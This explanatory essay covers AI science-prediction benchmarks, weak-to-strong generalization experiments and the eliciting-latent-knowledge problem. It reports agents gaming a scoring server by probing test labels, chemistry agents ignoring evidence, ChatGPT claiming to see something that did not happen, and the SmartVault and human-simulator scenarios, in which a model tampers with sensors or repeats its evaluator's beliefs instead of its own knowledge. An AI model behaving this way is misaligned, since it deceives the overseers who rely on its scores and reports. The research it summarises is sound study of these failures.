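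### Rankings that agents submit before seeing the results

The models in SciPredict could not look anything up or run calculations. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave newer models eight hours per task, a computer with a graphics processor, and web access. An agent might have to rank 13 versions of a chemical reaction that differ in one additive by how much product each yields. The measured values stay in a separate grading program until the agent has submitted its ranking.

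The benchmark has 100 public tasks from papers in Nature Portfolio journals and 16 private tasks based on unpublished experiments, whose results are not online. An agent could in principle find the public answers online, so the rules forbid looking for them and software screens what the agent retrieves.

The score is Spearman's rank correlation, adjusted for differences among the tasks. For n candidates without ties,

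ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a candidate's predicted and measured rank. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. Suppose an agent ranks five candidates but swaps the two lowest and reverses the top three. The differences are 1, 1, 2, 0 and 2, their squares add up to 10, and the score is 1 − 60/120, or 0.5. That agent would have put the best candidate in third place.

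Average scores on the public tasks ranged from 0.227 to 0.478, so even the best was slightly below this example. Six of the 13 setups, all using Claude or GPT-6 Astra models, scored at least 0.393, and the other seven scored at most 0.315. The averages for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 are based on fewer tasks because safety refusals ended most of their runs. On the private tasks, 12 of the 13 setups did significantly better than random, so the models can predict something about unpublished results. Running GPT-6 Astra at higher effort multiplied its typical running time by 4.8 without raising its score.

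The agents' rankings also agreed much more with one another (correlation 0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). Tu and colleagues attribute this partly to shared assumptions that an outcome steadily rises or falls as some property increases. A filter that kept only predictions on which several agents agreed would therefore favor predictions based on those assumptions, even where the assumptions are wrong.

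Scores on the public tasks probably understate how well the assumptions work. The experts avoided results that strictly rise or fall as one quantity varies, since an agent could predict those by extending the trend. They also chose most of the tasks partly for difficulty, which they judged mainly by GPT-6 Astra's scores in a pilot. The assumptions should do better in ordinary laboratory work, where simple trends are common, but they would still be of little help to a scientist looking for exceptions to those trends.

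### How a committed prediction earns trust

When an agent commits to a prediction in advance and it comes true, that can count in favor of a claim that sounds wrong. Tu and colleagues give the example of Dmitri Mendeleev, whose periodic table predicted the density and atomic weight of gallium years before chemists isolated it. The measurements supported his table, however strange it had looked.

Bayes' rule gives the amount of support such a success provides. Suppose an unfamiliar theory starts with a 0.1% chance of being true and makes a series of predictions. If the theory is true, each prediction has an 80% chance of success. If it is false, the chance of success is the one implied by the accepted view, which in the table is 10% for risky predictions and 70% for safe ones.

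| Successful predictions in a row | Chance the theory is true after risky predictions | Chance the theory is true after safe predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.11% |
| 2 | 6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 34% | 0.15% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.17% |

Each risky prediction that succeeds multiplies the odds by 8, while each safe one that succeeds multiplies them by only 1.14. A risky prediction that fails divides the odds by 4.5. The calculation assumes that the predictions are independent tests. Four predictions that all depend on the same miscalibrated instrument would provide little more evidence than one.

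The agent must commit to a prediction before seeing the result, because an explanation written afterward can be made to fit any result, even if the theory is false. The record must also include failures. An agent that makes 1,000 wild predictions, each with a 10% chance of success, will be right about 100 times and could look brilliant if it published only those. Science Prediction Universe limits this problem by fixing the list of tasks in advance, although refusals and other unscored runs leave gaps in the record.

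A good record may also make an agent's untested claims more credible, but only claims of a similar kind. An agent could score well by predicting expected outcomes and still do no better than chance on surprising ones. To check for this, a developer could separately score the agent on candidates it ranked very differently from the other agents. If measurements supported its rankings over theirs more often than not, its unfamiliar predictions would deserve some trust.

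### Evidence that chemistry agents ignored

An agent that runs its own experiments also has to use the results. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a study in which Kevin Jablonka, N. M. Anoop Krishnan and their colleagues gave AI agents laboratory problems, such as identifying the chemicals in an unknown solution. The agents could use tools that simulated experiments or, in some cases, ran real equipment. The researchers labeled what the agents did at each step of 619 tasks.

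The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the tasks and made claims without any support in 53%. They changed their output in response to contradictory evidence only 26% of the time.

One explanation is that the agents stuck to what they already expected. Krishnan favors a similar explanation, saying that an agent won't change its hypothesis or plan even when clear evidence shows it is wrong. Science News gives another example, in which ChatGPT predicted that when a YouTuber let go of one end of a pen while holding the other, the free end would swing down. The pen stayed level, but after watching the video, ChatGPT said, "I saw the pen rotate exactly as expected."

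The other explanation is carelessness. A careless agent loses track of results whether or not they fit its hypothesis, and the many unsupported claims suggest that this happened too. The 68% figure counts any task with at least one lapse, so it can be high even if lapses are rare. If a task had 20 steps and an agent had an independent 5.5% chance of ignoring evidence at each step, it would do so at least once in 68% of tasks.

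The 26% figure is better evidence of attachment because it concerns contradictory results, but it needs to be compared with how agents treat results that support their hypotheses. If they also used only about 26% of those properly, carelessness would explain both figures. Experimenters could give an agent the same task twice, with the tool returning the expected result once and an unexpected one the other time. An attached agent would neglect the unexpected result more often. Experimenters could also use invented chemicals, about which the model has no expectations, and see whether the neglect persists.

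Tu and colleagues found that some agents made the opposite mistake. These agents started with accurate rankings, then revised them because of assumptions they had not checked. Agents can therefore also lose a correct answer by giving it up too easily.

Whether the cause is carelessness or attachment affects what a developer should fix. A careless agent overlooks expected and surprising results alike, and a program that made it respond to every measurement might prevent much of this. An attached agent in effect filters results by familiarity, discarding mainly those that could have led to a discovery. It might respond to every measurement and still explain away the surprising ones. The study tested three language models but no reasoning models, so its percentages may not apply to newer agents.

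### Which claims get an experiment

An agent can learn only from experiments that someone runs, even if it interprets the results perfectly. An AI system can propose claims far faster than a laboratory can test them, so a person or a program has to choose which ones to test. Sehwag and colleagues describe a workflow in which a model predicts the outcomes of proposed experiments and picks the most promising. Researchers review its choices, run some of the experiments and archive the other ideas. If the model predicts that a true but unfamiliar claim will fail, the claim may stay in the archive untested, leaving no result to correct the prediction.

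A laboratory that tests only what it expects to succeed also learns little. Information theory measures the expected information from a yes-or-no test in bits. If the chance of a positive result is p, the test provides

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits on average. A claim with a 50% chance yields 1 bit, while a claim with a 95% chance yields only 0.29, the same as a claim with a 5% chance. This would favor claims in the middle, but it requires accurate probabilities, and the models in SciPredict could not tell which of their forecasts were reliable.

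One remedy is to reserve some tests for surprising claims. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 error-free tests. Half of the familiar claims it might test are true, but only 5% of the surprising ones are. If it uses all 100 tests on familiar claims, it confirms 50 findings. If it reserves 20 for surprising claims, it confirms 40 familiar findings and one surprising one. The reserve is worthwhile only if that surprising finding is worth more than the ten familiar ones given up.

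If 30% of the surprising claims are true, the reserve confirms six of them while giving up the same number of familiar discoveries as before, so a surprising discovery has to be worth only 1.7 familiar ones. The laboratory can't know which case applies without testing some surprising claims, but 20 tests would usually be enough to tell. At least four of the 20 would succeed about 89% of the time if 30% of such claims are true, but only about 2% of the time if 5% are.

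That estimate is fair only if the laboratory chooses the 20 at random from the claims its usual method rejected. It would probably make more discoveries by choosing surprising claims that come with risky, committed predictions, but their success rate would not apply to the other rejected claims. It could use half of the reserve for each purpose, but the estimate would be rougher. A reserve is especially useful if many laboratories rely on similar models, because agents with the same assumptions will tend to leave the same experiments undone.

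Running a cheap test first can help the reserve confirm more findings. For example, Anthropic's scientists could check for RNA copies of the phage's repeats without knowing what the repeats do. If a cheap test has a likelihood ratio of 8, about 30% of the surprising claims that pass it will be true, up from 5% without the test. Twenty full experiments on claims that passed would confirm about six surprising findings, compared with one if the claims had not been tested first.

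## Learning from a weaker supervisor's labels

Laboratories can test only a small share of the claims that AI systems make, so developers ask people or other models to judge the rest. Developers often use these judgments as labels to train the next model. If the judge is less capable than the model being trained, it will label some true claims as false even though the model could have recognized them as true. A model that copied every label would reject those claims too.

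In experiments since 2023, a capable model (the strong student) trained on labels from a less capable one (the weak supervisor) often doesn't copy every label, and it usually becomes more accurate than its supervisor. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. The labels act as a familiarity-based filter because they reflect the supervisor's beliefs, so this effect could let a correct claim survive even if the supervisor labels it false.

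### Performance gap recovered

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the standard experiment in three steps:

1. Researchers train a small model on correct labels and measure its performance.
2. The small model labels new examples, and the researchers train a larger model on those labels.
3. The researchers train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its performance is the ceiling.

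They then calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

Suppose the supervisor labels 80 of 100 items correctly and the ceiling is 90. The student gets 76 of those 80 right (95%) and 6 of the other 20 (30%). It scores 82%, so its PGR is (82 − 80)/(90 − 80), or 0.2.

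Very different students can have the same PGR. All three in this table score 82%.

| Right where the supervisor is right | Right where the supervisor is wrong | Supervisor's errors corrected | New errors | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 2 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 30% | 6 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 50% | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 0.2 |

The second column matters most for novel truths, because a supervisor that judges by accepted belief will label them false, which puts them among the supervisor's errors. A student can score well by copying the supervisor on familiar items, even if it rejects every true novel claim.

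The new errors matter too, because the supervisor, which accepts no novel claims, correctly labels the false ones as false. Suppose the student in the middle row has the same rates on novel claims alone, accepting 30% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of 6. If one novel claim in ten is true, a novel claim that this student accepts has a 40% chance of being true.

### GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor

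Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the experiment and the PGR measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves, and used small models in place of people. Their models came from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest.

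The experiments covered 22 sets of two-choice language questions, chess puzzles, and predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but by very different amounts. On the language questions, PGR was above 0.2 even with the weakest supervisors and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when student and supervisor were close in size. On ChatGPT preferences, it was usually about 0.1.

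Burns and colleagues also changed the training target so that the student could hold on to its own opinion. The new target is

(1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's current answer

where α is at most 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 20% chance of being true, while the student leans towards true, which counts as 1. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.8. Training now pushes the student towards "true" despite the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It did not help everywhere, and it slightly hurt smaller students. The rule strengthens whatever the student already leans towards, so it needs a student whose leanings are better than the labels.

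PGR doesn't reveal how many of the supervisor's errors a student corrected, but for questions with two answers we can work it out from how often the two models agree. Two models that are both wrong must have given the same answer, so

student's accuracy − agreement = supervisor's error rate × (2c − 1)

where c is the share of the supervisor's errors that the student corrects. The student in the worked example agrees with its supervisor on 90 items, 76 where both are right and 14 where both are wrong. Its accuracy is 8 points below its agreement, which gives c = 0.3.

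Burns and colleagues found that after ordinary training, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying some errors. With the modified target, agreement fell below the student's accuracy in a few settings, which by the formula means those students corrected more than half of their supervisor's errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

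### Errors that average out

A student can correct errors in its supervisor's labels if they follow no pattern. Suppose it treats 25 similar questions alike and learns the most common label among them. If each label has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, most of the labels will be wrong in only about one such group in 2,700. But if the supervisor misunderstands that kind of question, all 25 labels are wrong, and learning the most common one can't correct the error.

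Burns and colleagues tested this by constructing labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of error. Students became much more accurate than their labels when the errors were random, but improved very little when they could reproduce the supervisor's reasoning exactly. In the most extreme version, the researchers added the supervisor's opinion to every question, so the student could copy it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. The modified target raised it only to 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

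An accepted but false scientific belief produces patterned errors. LatGPT, the imagined model of 1543, would label every statement that the Earth moves as false, and a student trained on those labels would be learning from a perfectly consistent set.

### When students correct errors and when they copy them

Mathematical work since 2025 explains much of this in simplified models. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that a student inherits the supervisor's errors that it can represent and filters out the rest. One of their examples has three independent features, u, z and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The supervisor labels every item 2u + z + v. The student can use only u and z, so it learns 2u + z. Whether the student improves on the supervisor depends on what the true labels are.

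| True value | Supervisor's average squared error | Student's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −u/2 − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The average squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients in the difference from the truth. In the top row, the supervisor is off by 1.5u + z, so its error is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. The student does worse because it drops v, which was correct in the labels. In the bottom row, v has the wrong sign in the labels, so dropping it reduces the error.

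The labels, the items and the student are identical in both rows, so no amount of unlabeled data can show which row matches reality. Li and Cai prove that telling them apart requires some correct labels, though sometimes only a few. A developer therefore can't tell from the student's disagreements with the supervisor alone whether the student has found truths the supervisor missed.

Some disagreement is still necessary, since a student that copies its supervisor exactly can't outperform it. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, relate the student's gain to its misfit, meaning how far its predictions differ from the supervisor's. In Li and Cai's example, the misfit is the same in both rows but the student gains in only one, so misfit indicates improvement only under further conditions.

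It also helps if the two models know different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses complementary knowledge to explain how a student that is right 60% of the time could reach 75% by training on labels from a teacher that is right 70% of the time. The teacher has learned the task, and the student has knowledge from its earlier training. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) similarly finds, in a theoretical model, that the gain grows as teacher and student become less alike.

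The amount of training also affects whether a student outperforms its teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student with the same capacity and training rule as its teacher. In their main case, the student beats the teacher only if the number of labels lies in a middle range. With too few labels, it learns too little of the truth, and with too many, it also learns the teacher's mistakes. They cite a large study of language models in which the gain eventually shrank towards zero as teacher labels were added. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, find that when data are plentiful, students correct labels early in training but sometimes get worse later.

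Under favorable conditions, a student can be much more accurate than the weaker teacher that labeled its training data. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) derive a case in which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error would quarter the student's. With other targets or stopping times, the student improves on the teacher less or not at all.

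For discoveries, the most worrying result concerns a truth that the teacher can't represent. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyzes this case for linear regression. The student can filter out random noise in the teacher's labels, but if the teacher lacks part of the truth entirely, training on those labels suppresses that part in the student, even though the student could have learned it. More unlabeled data would only make the student match the teacher more closely.

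A student model may have the missing knowledge before it trains on a weaker supervisor's labels. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove for small networks that these labels can direct a student to a feature it partly learned in pretraining. The student needs fewer examples than the supervisor did, but the supervisor's errors still limit how precisely the student learns the feature. The proof assumes that the supervisor has learned the feature well, so it doesn't cover a supervisor who is wrong about a discovery.

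### Letting a checker overrule the teacher

If a program can check answers, the student doesn't have to match the teacher. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) warn that matching a weak teacher can suppress surprising behavior in the student when the teacher favors a different solution. In their method, the program's results alone determine what counts as an improvement, and the teacher affects only how quickly the student changes.

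Each training step slightly changes the student's preferences among possible next tokens. Suppose that, based on the checker's results, a step would move the student 4 units in the direction that the teacher moved during its own training, and 3 units in an unrelated direction. With a scaling strength of 0.5, the method increases the 4 to 6 and leaves the 3 unchanged. If the step would instead move the student 4 units in the direction opposite to the teacher's, the method also increases that to 6, so the student departs from the teacher faster whenever the checker's results support it.

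In tests with 4-billion-parameter teachers and 8-billion-parameter students, students trained with both a teacher and a checker reached the teacher's level in 33% to 67% fewer updates than students trained with the checker alone, and then surpassed it. Students trained only to match the teacher leveled off. But the combined method requires a checker, and a supervisor is most needed for tasks that have no checker.

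### Nine agents and a score of 0.97

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents searched for better ways to train on weak labels. The study used two small models from Alibaba. The supervisor, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, has half a billion parameters, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, has four billion.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer. Two similar tasks were to judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct and whether a piece of code was correct. The preference examples for training came from two public collections, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test included held-out examples from these collections and examples from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

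Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the preference task, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task in separate, isolated environments, sharing findings and code through a forum. They could send predictions to a server that held the correct labels and returned only a PGR. After five days, or 800 hours of combined work, they reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

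The agents could submit as often as they liked, so the 0.97 is partly a result of fitting the test. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Others changed their answer to a single test item and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right and used that answer instead of the supervisor. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

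Transfer to other tasks is a better test because the agents had not searched for methods on those tasks. The researchers took two methods found on the preference task and adjusted only their numerical settings.

| Method | Preferences | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second-best method | not given | 0.75 | worse than the supervisor |

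The best method therefore learned something that applies beyond one dataset, although it recovered less than half of the gap on code. The second method relied heavily on the student's untrained answers, which were much worse on code than on mathematics.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. The score improved by 0.5 points, which was within the range of chance. Anthropic describes this method in its summary as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78 on the small models. One trial of one method can't show that the others would fail, but it gives no evidence that the gains carry over to large models.

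The failed method shows that such techniques need a student whose own preferences are strong enough to override wrong labels. It uses Bayes' rule to combine the supervisor's label with the student's preference, after estimating how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of item. Suppose the student gives response A a 70% chance of being better and the supervisor prefers B. If the supervisor is right 75% of the time on such items, the chance that A is better falls to 44% and the supervisor's label is kept. If the supervisor is right only 55% of the time, the chance is 66% and the label changes. But if the student gives A only a 52% chance to begin with, even the less reliable supervisor's label is kept, with A at 47%. Wen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4's base model had preferences too weak to correct many labels. They suspect this was because they had it choose in a single token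 without reasoning first.

### Discarding labels that don't fit the stronger model

Two of the agents' other methods use the student as a filter on the supervisor's labels. Overlap Density, which reached a PGR of 0.75, works as follows:

1. The student converts every training example into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar examples close together.
2. A program scores each example on four measures. Two ask whether the supervisor's label fits the student's arrangement: whether a simple classifier can predict the label from the embedding, and how many of the nearest examples have the same label. The others favor examples in crowded regions and examples on which the supervisor is moderately confident, at around 89%.
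3. The program adds up the scores, giving each measure a weight, and keeps the top half of the examples, with both answers equally represented.
4. The student trains only on that half.

This might help by making the remaining labels more accurate. Suppose 700 of 1,000 labels are right, and the program keeps 420 of the right labels and 80 of the wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 70% to 84%. The student trains on half as many examples, but the number of wrong labels falls from 300 to 80.

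The other method, which reached 0.93, starts with a probe that reads the student's internal activity. Without using labels, the probe searches for a pattern that gives consistent verdicts when the two responses swap places. This pattern separates the better responses from the worse ones but doesn't show which group is which, so the program names the groups in the way that agrees with most of the supervisor's labels.

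The program then gives each example a weight. If the probe and the supervisor agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, it is the lower confidence multiplied by a small number. Suppose the probe is 90% confident, the supervisor is 70% confident, and the small number is 0.1. The weight is 0.9 if they agree and 0.07 if they don't, so the student trains about 13 times as often on an example where they agree.

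After that, the program makes random changes to the student and favors those that make its answers more confident and more consistent. Suppose the student gives A a 90% chance of beating B, but gives B a 20% chance of beating A when their order is reversed. The two chances add up to 110%, which is 10 points away from 100%, so its consistency is 0.9. Its confidence is 2 × 0.9 − 1, or 0.8, and its score is the product, 0.72. The method repeats all this 16 times and averages the results after dropping outliers. The score doesn't measure truth, so a student that was confidently and consistently wrong would also score well.

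Both methods filter by familiarity, but they measure it against the student's own representations instead of the supervisor's beliefs. That can help because the student is more capable than the supervisor, so a label that fits badly with the student's representations is more likely to be the supervisor's mistake than a truth the student can't recognize. If a human judge wrongly rejected a discovery that the model understood, such a filter could keep the model from learning from that rejection.

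Filtering labels by agreement between the supervisor and the probe helps more when the two make different errors. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the probe 80%. If their errors are independent, they agree on 62% of the examples, and 90% of the agreed labels are right. If they are both wrong on 15% of the examples instead of 6%, they agree on 80%, and only 81% of the agreed labels are right. The filter gives full weight to the wrong labels they agree on.

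Another weakness of Overlap Density is that it compares each label with the supervisor's other labels nearby, which may also be wrong. If the supervisor is wrong on 48 of 50 similar claims, the two correct labels look like outliers, and the program will tend to discard them and keep the errors. The student's representations can expose isolated mistakes, but they can't by themselves correct a supervisor that is wrong about a whole subject.

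EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, also got poor results from a similar experiment. It trained Llama 3 8B on labels from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and found weak-to-strong generalization on all 21 language datasets where there was room for improvement. It then used nearest neighbors or a simple classifier to predict labels from the student's internal activity, and dropped the 10% of labels that disagreed most with those predictions. The students did worse than with plain training. Overlap Density combines more measures and removes more data than this filter. The agents found it after many trials on one task, so its success may depend on that task and those models.

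### Alien science

Wen and colleagues report that the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. They describe most of the ideas as simple and intuitive but call a few "alien", including Overlap Density. If the researchers had filtered the proposals by their own expectations, they would have thrown out methods that worked. Those methods survived because the server scored their results against correct labels, regardless of how promising the ideas sounded.

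The agents themselves tended to favour familiar ideas. When all nine started without separate directions, they soon settled on a few similar ideas, such as having the student relabel its own training data. Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point kept the ideas varied and produced a higher final score.

The concern about "alien science" is that people may eventually be unable to tell whether the agents' ideas are sound. Wen and colleagues can still understand the agents' methods in far less time than it would take to invent them. But they expect agents rewarded only for results to eventually produce methods that are hard to verify. Anthropic adds that the ideas could become corrupted in ways that are hard for people to detect. The agents' tricks with the scoring server show that a high score isn't enough to establish that an idea is sound, since an agent that extracts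 the test labels has discovered nothing about training.

Wen and colleagues suggest training the agents to be legible to people. This could bring the filter back, because agents may learn to propose methods that resemble known ones if a person or model rewards easy explanations. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) use a rule that carries less of this risk. Each agent must write a short paper on its method before training a model, and it can't revise the paper after seeing the result. Another AI system checks that the code matches the description, so an odd method can pass if the agent describes it accurately. However, their agents worked on problems that benchmarks can grade, which the paper contrasts with tasks where flawed human judgment would let errors pass.

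### From test questions to discoveries

In nearly all of these experiments, a small model makes mistakes on questions that people can already answer. Using these experiments to predict how a capable model would learn from people who misjudge a discovery requires several assumptions.

One is that the student already has the relevant knowledge. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the questions in the language tests, or similar ones, may appear in the student's pretraining text. The labels then only have to bring out an answer that people have already written down. To reduce this problem, they used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise models that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of images and the best student on 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9% for that student, so its PGR was about 0.42. Weak labels can therefore bring out knowledge that a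 model never saw stated. But people already knew the categories, and the student only had to match what it had learned to them.

Another assumption, that human errors are as hard to copy as a small model's, is probably wrong, because language models learn by predicting human writing, which should make human errors easier to copy. Burns and colleagues worry that a model could learn to report what a human judge would conclude, an outcome known as the human simulator. PGR fell almost to zero when they wrote the supervisor's opinion into each question, and that test may be closer to this case than their main results are.

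Supervisors can label easy questions correctly, so a developer might train a student on those and hope that it learns to answer hard ones too. Burns and colleagues tested this in chess by training models on easy puzzles with correct labels. The models improved on puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they did about as well as models without this training, or slightly worse. Models trained on easy language questions did better, so the outcome depends on the subject.

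Finally, calculating PGR requires correct labels, both to score the student and to find the ceiling, and nobody has those for an undecided scientific question. EleutherAI concludes that even when a model generalizes in the desired direction, people need something more reliable than ordinary human supervision to verify that it has. Li and Cai's example gives a mathematical reason, because the same set of labels is consistent with two possible truths.

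A closer test would use questions that experts once got wrong and that a proof or experiment has since settled. Researchers could take a model whose training text ends before these results and train it on predictions that experts made before each result. On held-out questions, they would count how often the model accepts claims that the experts rejected, separately for true and false claims. If the model accepted 30% of the true claims, about 80 of them would be enough to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points.

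## Answers the evaluator cannot check: eliciting latent knowledge

A capable model may work out the answer to a question that experts have not settled. Getting the model to report that answer is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the person who asks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, described this problem in 2021 using a thought experiment about a diamond.

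### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond from thieves. An AI system runs its machinery in ways too complicated for the owner to follow, so the owner watches the diamond through a camera. The system chooses its actions in three steps:

1. A predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show.
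2. Another model, trained on people's judgments, scores how good the forecast video looks.
3. The system carries out the sequence with the highest score.

These steps reward plans for producing a good picture, even if the diamond is gone. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera scores as well as one that keeps the thief out. But the predictor's calculations must reflect the difference between the two plans, or it could not predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft. This is what Christiano and colleagues mean when they write that the predictor "knows" about the tampering. The owner could install more cameras, but a capable enough system might find plans that fool those too.

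The developers can instead add a reporter, a part of the model that has access to the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They can train it only on situations that people fully understand, such as when a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They have to hope that it also answers honestly when the tampering is invisible.

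### Two reporters with the same score

Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator finds the relevant part of the predictor's calculations and puts it into words. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports its location. A human simulator uses only the video and the actions, and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

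The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still there?"

| What happened | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it and tampered visibly with the camera | No | No |
| A thief took it and tampered invisibly with the camera | No | Yes |

Training can include only cases where the diamond is safe or the tampering is visible, and both reporters answer all of these correctly. The developers can't add the invisible theft, because they would label it "yes" themselves.

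Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse when they are predictable. Suppose people label 1,000 training questions and get ten wrong because a trick of the light always fools them. The translator matches 990 of the labels and the simulator matches all 1,000, so training that rewards agreement with the labels favors the simulator. If the ten errors were random slips, the simulator could not predict them, and both reporters would score 990.

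The same thing can happen with a discovery. Suppose a model has correctly inferred from published measurements that the accepted cause of a disease is wrong, but its evaluators believe the accepted account. They will mark the translator wrong for reporting the inference and the simulator right for repeating the accepted account. A human simulator is in effect a familiarity-based filter inside the model, with the evaluator's beliefs as its reference corpus. It withholds the correct answer before any external filter can assess it. If clergymen had graded LatGPT this way, it could have worked out that the Earth moves without ever reporting it.

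### The impossibility theorem, premise by premise

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) proves a formal version of this worry. It models the world as a network of variables, including the agent's answer and its reward, with arrows from causes to effects. In one example, an AI weather reporter receives measurements of temperature, rain and wind, and someone asks whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers have no record of it, so the reward can't depend on it directly.

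They distinguish truthful answers from honest ones. An answer about a variable Y is truthful if it gives Y's actual value. It is honest if it gives the value y that the agent itself considers most probable, which means that for every other value ŷ,

Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes)

with the probabilities taken from the agent's own picture of the world. The theorem then has four premises:

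1. Developers reward only what they can observe. The agent earns 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes during training.
3. The evaluator would make a mistake in at least one situation outside training.
4. The training method is indifferent between agents that perform perfectly in training, so for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

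The proof compares the goal of saying what is true with the goal of saying what the evaluator believes. Under the second premise, the same answers serve both goals in every training situation. An agent that always says what the evaluator believes therefore earns full reward, and under the fourth premise, training may produce it. Under the third premise, in at least one situation this agent repeats the evaluator's false belief even though its own picture of the world is correct. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that checks computer code. An engineer may label every training example correctly and still miss subtle bugs later, and the training scores would be the same whether the agent learned to find bugs or to predict the engineer.

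They conclude that no such training method produces an honest agent "with certainty". The theorem doesn't give the probability of getting a simulator, which could be 99% or one in a billion. A developer might get an honest agent every time and still be unable to confirm this from the agent's rewards.

A companion theorem drops the assumption of a perfect evaluator and reaches a stronger conclusion. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is a simulator. This holds for almost all environments in which the best answers depend on how the world works and the agent's answers affect only its reward. Real models don't earn the highest possible reward, so they may fail to learn some of the evaluator's errors and stay honest on those questions. This is one possible explanation for a positive PGR in the weak-to-strong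 experiments.

### What the theorem leaves open

The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt, because real training favors some solutions over others, and there is evidence that it tends to find simple ones first. If translating its own calculations is simpler for a model than working out what people would think, training may usually produce the translator. Nobody knows which is simpler in a large model, and the answer could vary by subject.

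Developers could also make the third premise less important by giving evaluators better instruments, so that they are wrong in fewer situations. This can't remove the problem for discoveries, which by definition the evaluators don't yet know.

Developers could also look inside the model. The theorem covers training that depends only on the agent's behavior, and Friedl and colleagues name feedback based on a model's internal workings as a direction for further research. They also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. If a model relies on a concept that people lack, it isn't clear what an honest answer about that concept would be.

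ARC had already invited proposals of this kind. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* report 197 entries and $274,000 in awards, and set out counterexamples to the main families of ideas. One family relied on continuity, penalizing a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state barely changes. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on. Once the screen rises between two frames of the video, the human simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe", while the translator's answer stays the same. But a predictor might represent the world in sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then jump too.

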